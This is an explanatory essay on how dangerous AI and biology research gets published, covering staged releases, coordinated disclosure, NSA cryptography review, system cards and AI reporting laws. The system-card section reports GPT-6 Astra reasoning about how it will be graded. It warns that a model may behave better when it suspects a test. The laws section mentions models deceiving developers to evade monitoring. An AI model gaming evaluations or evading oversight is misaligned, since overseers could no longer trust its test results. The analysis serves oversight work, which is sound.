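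The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. In O'Brien's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), the company says Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because it was unsure how people might combine the model with other tools, but it was acting at the government's request and opposed making such approval permanent. Many security experts also criticised the action against Fable 5. Alex Stamos of Stanford University said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for it.

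Google's restriction followed the 2019 pattern more closely. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that at the end of September, Google announced it would limit Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts for the time being, to keep hackers from misusing it. Unlike the readers of GPT-2's fake news, these first users can remove some of the danger themselves by using the model to find and patch security flaws before attackers get the same help.

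The four researchers with the hypothetical flaw-finding agent could copy this arrangement by running the agent on their own server and letting only software maintainers use it at first. They would have limited time to do so, because open models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

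## Publishing the result but withholding part of it

Authors can publish a finding but withhold the parts of the work that would help a misuser most, either permanently or until the danger has passed. In a staged release, by contrast, a laboratory usually expects to release the whole model eventually. To choose what to withhold, authors need to analyse the risks of the claim, the evidence, the method, the data and the code separately. A part is worth withholding if it would save a misuser a lot of work, defenders can protect themselves without it, and people can't easily get it elsewhere. These conditions seldom justify withholding the claim itself, because people can't defend themselves against a danger they don't know about.

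### Private notice, repair, then publication

Computer-security researchers have a routine for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainer writes a patch and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes, often on a date set in advance so that a slow maintainer can't keep the flaw secret. Some security conferences, such as USENIX, include this private report in their submission rules.

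The routine only delays publication of the details. Once users have installed the patch, the details are much less useful to an attacker, but other researchers can still learn from them. Only a few people need to keep the secret, and only until the flaw is repaired. Without a repair, authors have no obvious date to publish. The editors who withheld the botulinum sequence, for example, could only promise to wait for an antidote.

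Slow repairs are also a problem, because someone else may find the flaw first. If the chance of that is *p* each month, the secret survives a repair lasting *T* months with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the secret has an 86% chance of staying hidden through a repair that takes three months, 60% if the repair takes ten months and 29% if it takes two years. Even a quick patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

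### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Microsoft researchers followed the same routine with a weakness in DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, the researchers began a confidential project to test whether AI protein-design tools could defeat those checks. Microsoft Research's *What does it mean to paraphrase a protein?* (2025) compares the technique to paraphrasing, because the tools reword a toxic protein so that it looks different but may still work. Thousands of reworded versions got past the screening software. This work was done on computers, so it revealed a gap in the screening but didn't prove that the reworded proteins would be toxic.

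According to Eric Horvitz's *When AI Meets Biology* (Microsoft Research, 2025), a small group at the workshop agreed that this was biology's version of a "zero-day", a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. The team then spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test the screening software and write patches. It waited until suppliers had widely adopted the patches before publishing in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

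Even after the patches, the paper's methods could still help someone look for new gaps, so the team had to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold more. The team chose managed access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

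IBBIS holds the data and code in tiers according to how dangerous they are, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most important software. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and is supposed to admit only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

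This arrangement provided an organisation willing to store the details and vet the people who asked for them, which the H5N1 dispute had lacked. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Under the plan, IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. *Science* accepted these terms, and Horvitz believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

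The case is a good example of a risk analysis determining what authors released and when. It is harder to say how much danger this averted. Horvitz reports that suppliers around the world adopted the patches and that screening became significantly better at catching AI-designed sequences, but he is describing his own team's project. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that many suppliers screen orders voluntarily, and a patch does nothing at a company that doesn't screen. The design tools were also open source, so a skilled person could still repeat the research, though doing so without the withheld material mainly takes more work.

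The scheme would be expensive to copy. The four researchers with the flaw-finding agent could sort their code into tiers in an afternoon, but they would need someone to judge applications for access for years after their grant ended. A university or conference could run one access service for many papers, which would be cheaper than setting up one for each.

### AI-designed bacteriophages

Later, in August 2026, the same journal, *Science*, published a biological result whose authors had released far more. The researchers had used an AI model to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and then made them. Pappas reports that the viruses were more than 90% similar to certain known ones and were dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*. As a further precaution, the model's developers had left viruses that infect plants or animals out of its training data. These precautions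 were largely voluntary.

The team therefore restricted what went into the model and what it was used to make, but not who could have it. The model is open source, and others have already adapted it for different tasks. The researchers also posted a preprint in September 2025, eleven months before the journal version, so tiered access at *Science* would have come too late.

Pappas quotes five outside experts. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on biotechnology safeguards, said the field was "moving very quickly". Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, urged great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex organisms, and didn't think anyone should do so yet without safeguards. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London pointed out that rules already cover laboratory safety, genetic modification and dangerous pathogens. She saw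 the challenge as connecting them to design work now done on computers.

The other two discussed how governments might respond. Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead at IBBIS, said policymakers feared that too much regulation would stop useful research. For example, new bacteriophages could attack antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and harmless viral shells could carry gene therapies into the body. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought American lawmakers were waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before acting.

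Nobody yet knows how reliably leaving data out of training keeps a biological model from acquiring a dangerous ability.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed separate access tiers for data in 2026. They would restrict data that could teach a model how to make viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease, evade immunity or resist treatment. The idea resembles biosafety levels, which confine work on pathogens such as Ebola to high-security laboratories. Most biological data would presumably remain open, since the restrictions would cover only data related to these abilities.

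Restricting data has an advantage over restricting a finished model, because it limits what every later developer can easily build, including those who intend to publish their weights. It can't recall data that people have already copied, so it would be most useful for data from experiments that nobody has published yet. It also burdens researchers studying vaccines and treatments, who need some of the same data, so the scheme would be tolerable only if their applications were processed quickly.

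### Voluntary review of cryptography in the 1980s

In biology, scientists designed these controls largely for themselves. The pressure in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of an engineering conference, warning that presenting papers on cryptography might violate arms-export law. The NSA's director later denied that the agency was behind the letter. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

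The next year, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret or face a fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. A nine-member study group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, considered but rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers. The members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

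Under their plan, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each one with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director chose two of its members and the president's science adviser chose three. Authors and publishers could also ignore the advice.

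By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases the parties reached a solution that satisfied everyone. But authors decided what to send, so these figures leave out any sensitive papers the agency never saw. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Davida, the only member of the group who opposed the plan, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) concluded that the voluntary system had failed and proposed legislation for limited review before publication.

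The NSA was probably the most expert reader these authors could have found, but it wasn't neutral. Wallerstein writes that the government feared, among other things, that a paper might alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get flaws fixed, but for an agency that reads other countries' messages, a fix can itself be harmful.

Wallerstein also cautioned that the arrangement suited cryptography because the field was unusual. Only a few dozen people worked in it, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency reviewing the papers used cryptography itself and understood it. Few other sciences had all these advantages, and by 2026 cryptography had lost some of them.

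### Weaknesses found by AI models

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had developed with a Claude model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages. The other was a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in detail and notes that neither affects any system in use. On 30 November the company published further findings, on lattice cryptography, which underlies many of the newer encryption methods.

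Anthropic treated another set of results very differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They didn't name the affected systems.

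They did publish the remedy, which is to switch to the new "post-quantum" standards. Governments had already adopted these as protection against future quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect them because they rely on different mathematics. An organisation can therefore protect itself without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old standards. This is a strong reason to withhold the methods, at least for a while.

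But switching takes much longer than installing a patch. The two companies had expected their own move to take several years and are now aiming for the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Switching also cannot protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, if the old encryption later fails.

The government reportedly wanted to control the research as well as the publication. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one source, and Google's had almost stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it was unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement did not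 announce a pause.

| | Early 1980s | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the results | A few dozen researchers, many at universities | AI companies testing unreleased models |
| When the NSA hears of them | When authors submit a paper | Soon after discovery, with a proposed right to see significant findings first |
| What it asks for | Changes, deletions or delays to a paper | Reportedly, a pause in the research |
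| How researchers can object | Ignore the advice or appeal to a committee | No appeal reported |
| Possible stronger rules | Compulsory review, which the study group rejected | Security clearances for sensitive work, and limits on what customers can do with AI |

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its latest proposals as formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Mandatory clearances would be the tightest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

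Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won computing's Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published an objection, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the day before the companies' statement. She accepts that people should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, particularly when defenders need time, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

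Officials can reasonably reply that an unpublished discovery can still leak, and VandeHei reports that some feared China would steal the companies' work. A laboratory that pauses has less to steal, but it also stops finding weaknesses in other systems, which remain whether or not anyone in America is looking for them. A pause makes most sense as a short break to improve security around the models. Once that is done, Goldwasser's argument is stronger.

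OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that codebreaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. In their statement, however, the two companies cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### What withholding costs

Other people can't check a result they can't see. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how much harder some results are to check than others, even when authors publish everything. Anyone can test a complete attack like the one on a weaker version of HAWK, because its code recovers keys in a few hours. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts may still need to decide whether the theorem means what its authors think.

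The unpublished weaknesses are a difficult case. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, so they can't convince sceptics simply by decrypting a message. A well-informed outsider could not tell whether there was anything to hide. A week before the joint statement, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, was still giving a reason to doubt that AI laboratories were withholding encryption breakthroughs.

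Managed access only partly solves this problem. Scientists approved by IBBIS can replicate the Microsoft study, but everyone else must trust their reports, and the non-disclosure terms limit what those reports can contain. Anthropic and OpenAI could make a similar arrangement with a few independent cryptographers, who would publish only whether the findings were correct and how urgent they were.

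Managed access gives power to whoever chooses the readers. IBBIS asks for an affiliation, which a professor at a famous university can supply more easily than an independent researcher. Horvitz describes no way for people to appeal if the committee turns them down. The 1980s plan was better in this respect because it had an appeal committee, and most of its members came from outside the NSA. A similar committee for managed access would take little work, since it would meet only when someone complained.

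Nationality could exclude people more completely than reputation does. One of Geo News' sources said that some cryptographers from outside the United States could have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to read it. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or move them off important research. Early knowledge is also worth money. When the government and technology companies warned on 2 December that some encryption was weaker than believed, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

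Insiders accept these drawbacks if secrecy gives defenders enough time, but other groups may not wait. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for this, although they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones.

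According to one of the Reuters sources, Chinese models were an estimated 90 days behind American ones. A laboratory 90 days behind Anthropic would reach Anthropic's October position in January 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI may still be replacing their own encryption. This is only a rough guide, because a general gap between models doesn't predict when someone will find a particular weakness. But many other organisations first heard of the problem in December, and most of them will probably take longer to switch.

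## System cards and legal duties to report risks

Most people first encounter a new AI capability in a product rather than a paper, and its developer may never submit a paper to a conference that could review its ethics. Companies therefore moved the risk analysis into a system card, which they publish with the model, and several governments now require parts of it.

### From model cards to system cards

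The system card began as a shorter document called a model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed attaching one to each trained model so that buyers and regulators could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a model card has nine sections, which cover matters such as the data, the measures of performance and the ethical risks the developers foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two examples, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that scores comments for toxicity.

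Many developers adopted model cards but skipped some sections. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least.

A model card suits a model with a single task. A tester can show a smile detector thousands of faces and report its error rate for each group of people. Nobody can list everything people will ask of a language model, and much of its safety depends on things outside the model, such as filters, terms of use and staff who watch for abuse. A system card also covers these safeguards. An early example, OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4, described how more than 50 outside experts had tried to draw harmful answers out of the model, and what OpenAI had changed before release.

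### Inside a 2026 system card

System cards have since become very long. Anthropic's card for two models, published in September 2026, ran to more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A card of that length mixes measurements that outsiders could in principle check with judgments they have to take on trust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is a good example for telling the two apart, with Anthropic's cards for comparison.

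OpenAI tested Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Some of the tests were honeypots, which give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. On 9 September, OpenAI revised this part of the card to identify the tests it had constructed after training, which the model couldn't have been trained on. OpenAI also added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

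A little arithmetic shows why. If a model misbehaves with probability *q* in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs falls to 5% when the failure rate *q* is about 3/*n*. A clean record over 1,000 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 0.3%. If customers put the model in similar situations a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. OpenAI reports on "metagaming", in which Astra reasons about how someone will grade it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a very large clean record would be misleading.

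The test results are evidence, but OpenAI only gives its assurance that customers will see similar behaviour. This distinction is easier to miss in the company's summary for general readers, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. The comparison measures how the model responds, and a more capable model can respond better and still do more damage. Suppose the old model carried out 2% of the hacking requests it should have refused, and the new one carries out 1% but its attacks succeed four times as often. The same number of requests would then lead to twice as many successful attacks.

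Companies define levels of capability at which they promise stronger precautions. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it. An admission like this is usually more believable than a denial because it creates extra work for the company, but it also advertises a powerful product, as critics suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-2.

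Naming an outside contributor makes a result more credible, though how much depends on what the contributor did. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two days later added a credit to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for contributing to a virology test. Supplying questions for a test is different from running it, and neither amounts to agreeing that the model is safe to release. Readers need to know which of these the contributor did, and whether the company could veto what the contributor published. The British and American government testers who examined Kimi K3 published their own assessment, so readers didn't have to rely on Moonshot's account of the findings.

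Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 does not have these safeguards. Anyone can try to get past Fable's safeguards, so outsiders can test Anthropic's description of them soon after release. Far fewer people can check how well the company controls access to Mythos.

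The release decision is the part of a system card that depends most on the company's judgment, and companies often justify a release by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 has no new alignment properties of concern. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it is probably wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason. OpenAI offered Astra to selected customers before a wider release. Customers can confirm this, but it doesn't establish that the wider release was safe.

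According to the change logs, Anthropic corrected mislabelled figures in the June card and the setting reported for Fable 5's best result on one test. OpenAI added a caution about reliability six days after Astra's launch. Prompt corrections are much better than none, but a customer who read the Astra card on the first day and decided to rely on the model would have missed that caution, which was the card's most useful warning.

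### Late and missing cards in 2025

Until 2026, American companies published system cards under voluntary commitments. In July 2023, leading developers promised the White House they would report publicly on the capabilities, limits and risks of significant new models. In May 2024, a larger group made similar promises at a summit in Seoul. Two releases in the spring of 2025 showed how much discretion these promises left to companies.

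Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, too late to help people who were already using the model decide whether to start. Google told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because the release was experimental. The card was brief, and outside experts complained that it left out too much for them to judge whether Google was keeping its commitments. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge.

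OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model", meaning that it was not among the most capable. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since the 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any already available, and writing a full report on every minor update would take staff away from the dangerous models. But OpenAI was deciding for itself whether its model was powerful enough to need a report that it would then have to write. The next month, it opened a web page of safety results that included some of the missing measurements for GPT-4.1, but not the reasoning that a full card would contain.

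These cases don't show how common the problem was. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gives a broader picture by scoring 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose.

| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Average of all 13 | 41 |

The average had been 58 in 2024. Some of the fall comes from harder questions and new companies in the sample, so it doesn't mean every developer became more secretive, though Meta's score did fall from 60 to 31. The index also covers training data, computing power and effects on society, so a company could write an excellent risk analysis and still score badly. IBM's score of 95 is evidence that a commercial developer can answer nearly all the questions.

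### What the laws require

Three American states have turned parts of the voluntary practice into law, using very similar texts. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

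The European Union's AI Act sets the legal duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers one voluntary way to meet them. Companies that follow the code must write a "model report", which the code describes in detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

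| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report on risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Companies that sign, for models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
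| What they must provide | A public summary of risk assessments and their results | The same | The same in machine-readable form, plus a yearly outside audit | A full report to the EU's AI Office |
| When | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release; audit report within 30 days of receiving it | By release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first |
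| What they may redact | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | The same | The same | Only what national security law requires |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

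All three states accept a system card as the public report. They also require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how the company defines its thresholds, uses outside evaluators and decides on releases. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to defend under these rules, because they make no exception for experimental releases. Whether OpenAI could omit a card for GPT-4.1 would depend on computing power, which is a more objective test than whether a model is "frontier", though outsiders can't check it unless the developer reveals how much it used.

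The required analysis covers only a small part of what companies already publish. The states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes bias, privacy and most of the other harms in DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy. On a plain reading, it also excludes a model's help to a human hacker who directs each step, however much damage the hacker does, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts largely on its own.

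The $500 million revenue threshold creates another gap. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would still have to report serious incidents. The penalty clauses for missing documents apply only to large developers.

Companies also write the frameworks they have to obey, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. They can change a framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later, though critics would then have something specific to object to.

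The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most 0.01% of that for a first violation in any of the three states, compared with up to 3%, or $300 million, in the EU. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the legislature had originally set maximum penalties ten times as high, at $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for repeat offences, before the amendment reduced them. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a dangerous model and then releasing it.

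Illinois's audits address a different weakness: readers of a redacted summary can't tell what the company left out. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the company, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor judges whether the company substantially complied with the act, so an auditor could catch a company that skipped a test its framework required, but might well find no fault if the framework never required the test.

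The EU code asks for much stronger evidence. A company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score. It must also say whether outsiders influenced the decision to proceed, or justify not involving any. The company must update the report when something seriously undermines the case for safety, and it normally sends a new one every six months for its most capable models.

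artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement actions the regulator can take from August 2026. The EU's rules therefore come closer than any American law to giving a full risk analysis to someone who can act on it. The public sees less, because companies need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to comply with the AI Act another way.

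None of this would affect the four researchers with the flaw-finding agent. They didn't train a model with close to 10^26 operations, they have no revenue, and New York exempts academic research at its universities. The company whose model drives the agent would have to publish a risk summary, but only the researchers know that their additions let the agent find a flaw for a few dollars. A rule requiring them to write about this would have to come from a conference, a funder or their university.

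### Research and models that stay inside the company

A reporting duty that begins at release does not cover work that a company never releases. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff said the aim was to protect Google's commercial position, and that the company had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google replied that it routinely publishes security research under a responsible disclosure policy.

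An embargo like this can delay misuse, since outsiders get a new method six months later. It also delays public discussion of the method's dangers, even though the company can use the method immediately. No state law requires a report on a new training method as such. The EU code covers some of this research, because a company's model report to the AI Office must describe developments that materially change the risks. The code's examples include new architectures that use computing power much more efficiently. But the duty applies only if the company puts a model on the European market, and the information goes to officials.

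Unreleased models are a bigger problem. A company can use a model for its own programming and research for months before offering it to customers, or never offer it at all.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it. But someone could still steal the model, it could misbehave while it has access to the company's computers, and staff could use it to build something more powerful. The reporting laws probably don't give companies much reason to keep models internal, because a system card costs far less than a successful product earns. Fear of what a model might do is a much stronger reason, so risk analysis may matter most for the models that companies keep internal.

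The states' laws cover internal use, but mostly without public disclosure. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, and a company's framework must explain how it manages risks from its own use of its models. This requirement would apply, for example, to a large developer that spends two years using its strongest model to write code and run experiments without offering it to anyone else.

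| Law | What the public would learn | What officials would learn |
|---|---|---|
| California | The company's general framework | Summaries of any internal-use risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets; critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | The company's general framework | The same summaries, on another schedule only if the state agrees; critical incidents within 72 hours |
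| Illinois | The framework and a redacted yearly audit, from 2028 | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| EU code | Nothing specific to this model | Possibly some details in a report on another model, such as plans for more advanced versions |

California, Illinois and New York also exempt models that a company shares with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, so a company could let a testing institute examine its model for months without publishing a report. This exemption is sensible, because a duty to publish would discourage early outside testing. But giving the model to a few selected customers, as OpenAI did with Astra, counts as deployment and requires a report.

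The duty to report incidents has a similar exception. A company must tell the state if a model deceives the company to get around its monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But this doesn't apply if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. Deception in such a test could still appear in the quarterly summaries if the company treated it as part of a risk assessment.

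Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, with good reason, because rivals and thieves would learn what to look for from a detailed public account of an unreleased model. But these laws don't let the officials who receive a summary make the company change how it uses the model. They can pass on a warning, and the attorney general can sue if the company breaks its own framework or misleads the state.

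Lawmakers could close part of the gap by building on existing statutory language. Every state framework must cover the company's decision to use a model "extensively internally". A legislature could require a full, confidential report when a company makes that decision, with the test results and samples that the EU requires at release, and let the agency that receives it order a pause.

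## Whether writing a risk analysis changes what people do

AI companies, conferences and funders now ask for a lot of writing about risk. Most research on this writing examines the text, but a few studies look at what people did afterwards. The evidence is best for authors, because they answer surveys and post revised papers. There is less evidence about users, and none of these studies measures misuse.

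### Grants that depend on a risk statement

In 2020, Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before receiving money from certain AI grants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it covered six large grants and 35 small "seed" grants.

Applicants write a page or more about their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how researchers in their field should reduce those risks, and how their own design does so. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants often named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. Once the funder has chosen proposals on scientific merit, at least two professors from different fields read each statement. These reviewers can ask the applicants to respond and, as a last resort, advise against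 funding. In the first year, the reviewers wanted responses on all six large grants and ten of the seed grants, and they eventually supported all 41 projects.

One seed project was developing sensors to detect stress at work. Its researchers recognised that oppressive employers might use the sensors for surveillance, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and another exchange, the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. An employer could still build a version without the protections.

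Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample is small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that did not respond, the share across all 35 would be about 38%.

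In interviews with 16 of the grant holders, only four could name something concrete they had changed. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question, with buildings as just one application. Six others said it was too early to point to changes, though they expected some. Five saw no effect. The last had already collected the data that worried the panel, so even a review at the funding stage came too late to affect that collection.

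The survey has no comparison group, and nobody recorded the researchers' plans before the review. Some participants had applied for the grant partly because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually willing to change. Still, the interviews suggest one way the process could work. An engineer described spending two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" so that the panel wouldn't embarrass the team by finding them first. Many researchers who wrote statements for NeurIPS in 2020, by contrast, thought reviewers had ignored them.

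By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). In one striking case, researchers proposed a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working from the examples on the statement form, they realised that someone could use it to develop poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. In response, the review's staff developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

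This is good evidence that a form can make researchers notice a danger and act on it, though the institute chose the example and doesn't describe what happened to the tool. The institute also doesn't report how many promised precautions researchers carried out. The original plan was to check each project every year alongside its grant report. If the staff have done that, Stanford may already have the records to calculate the figure.

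### What researchers remember and what they resubmit

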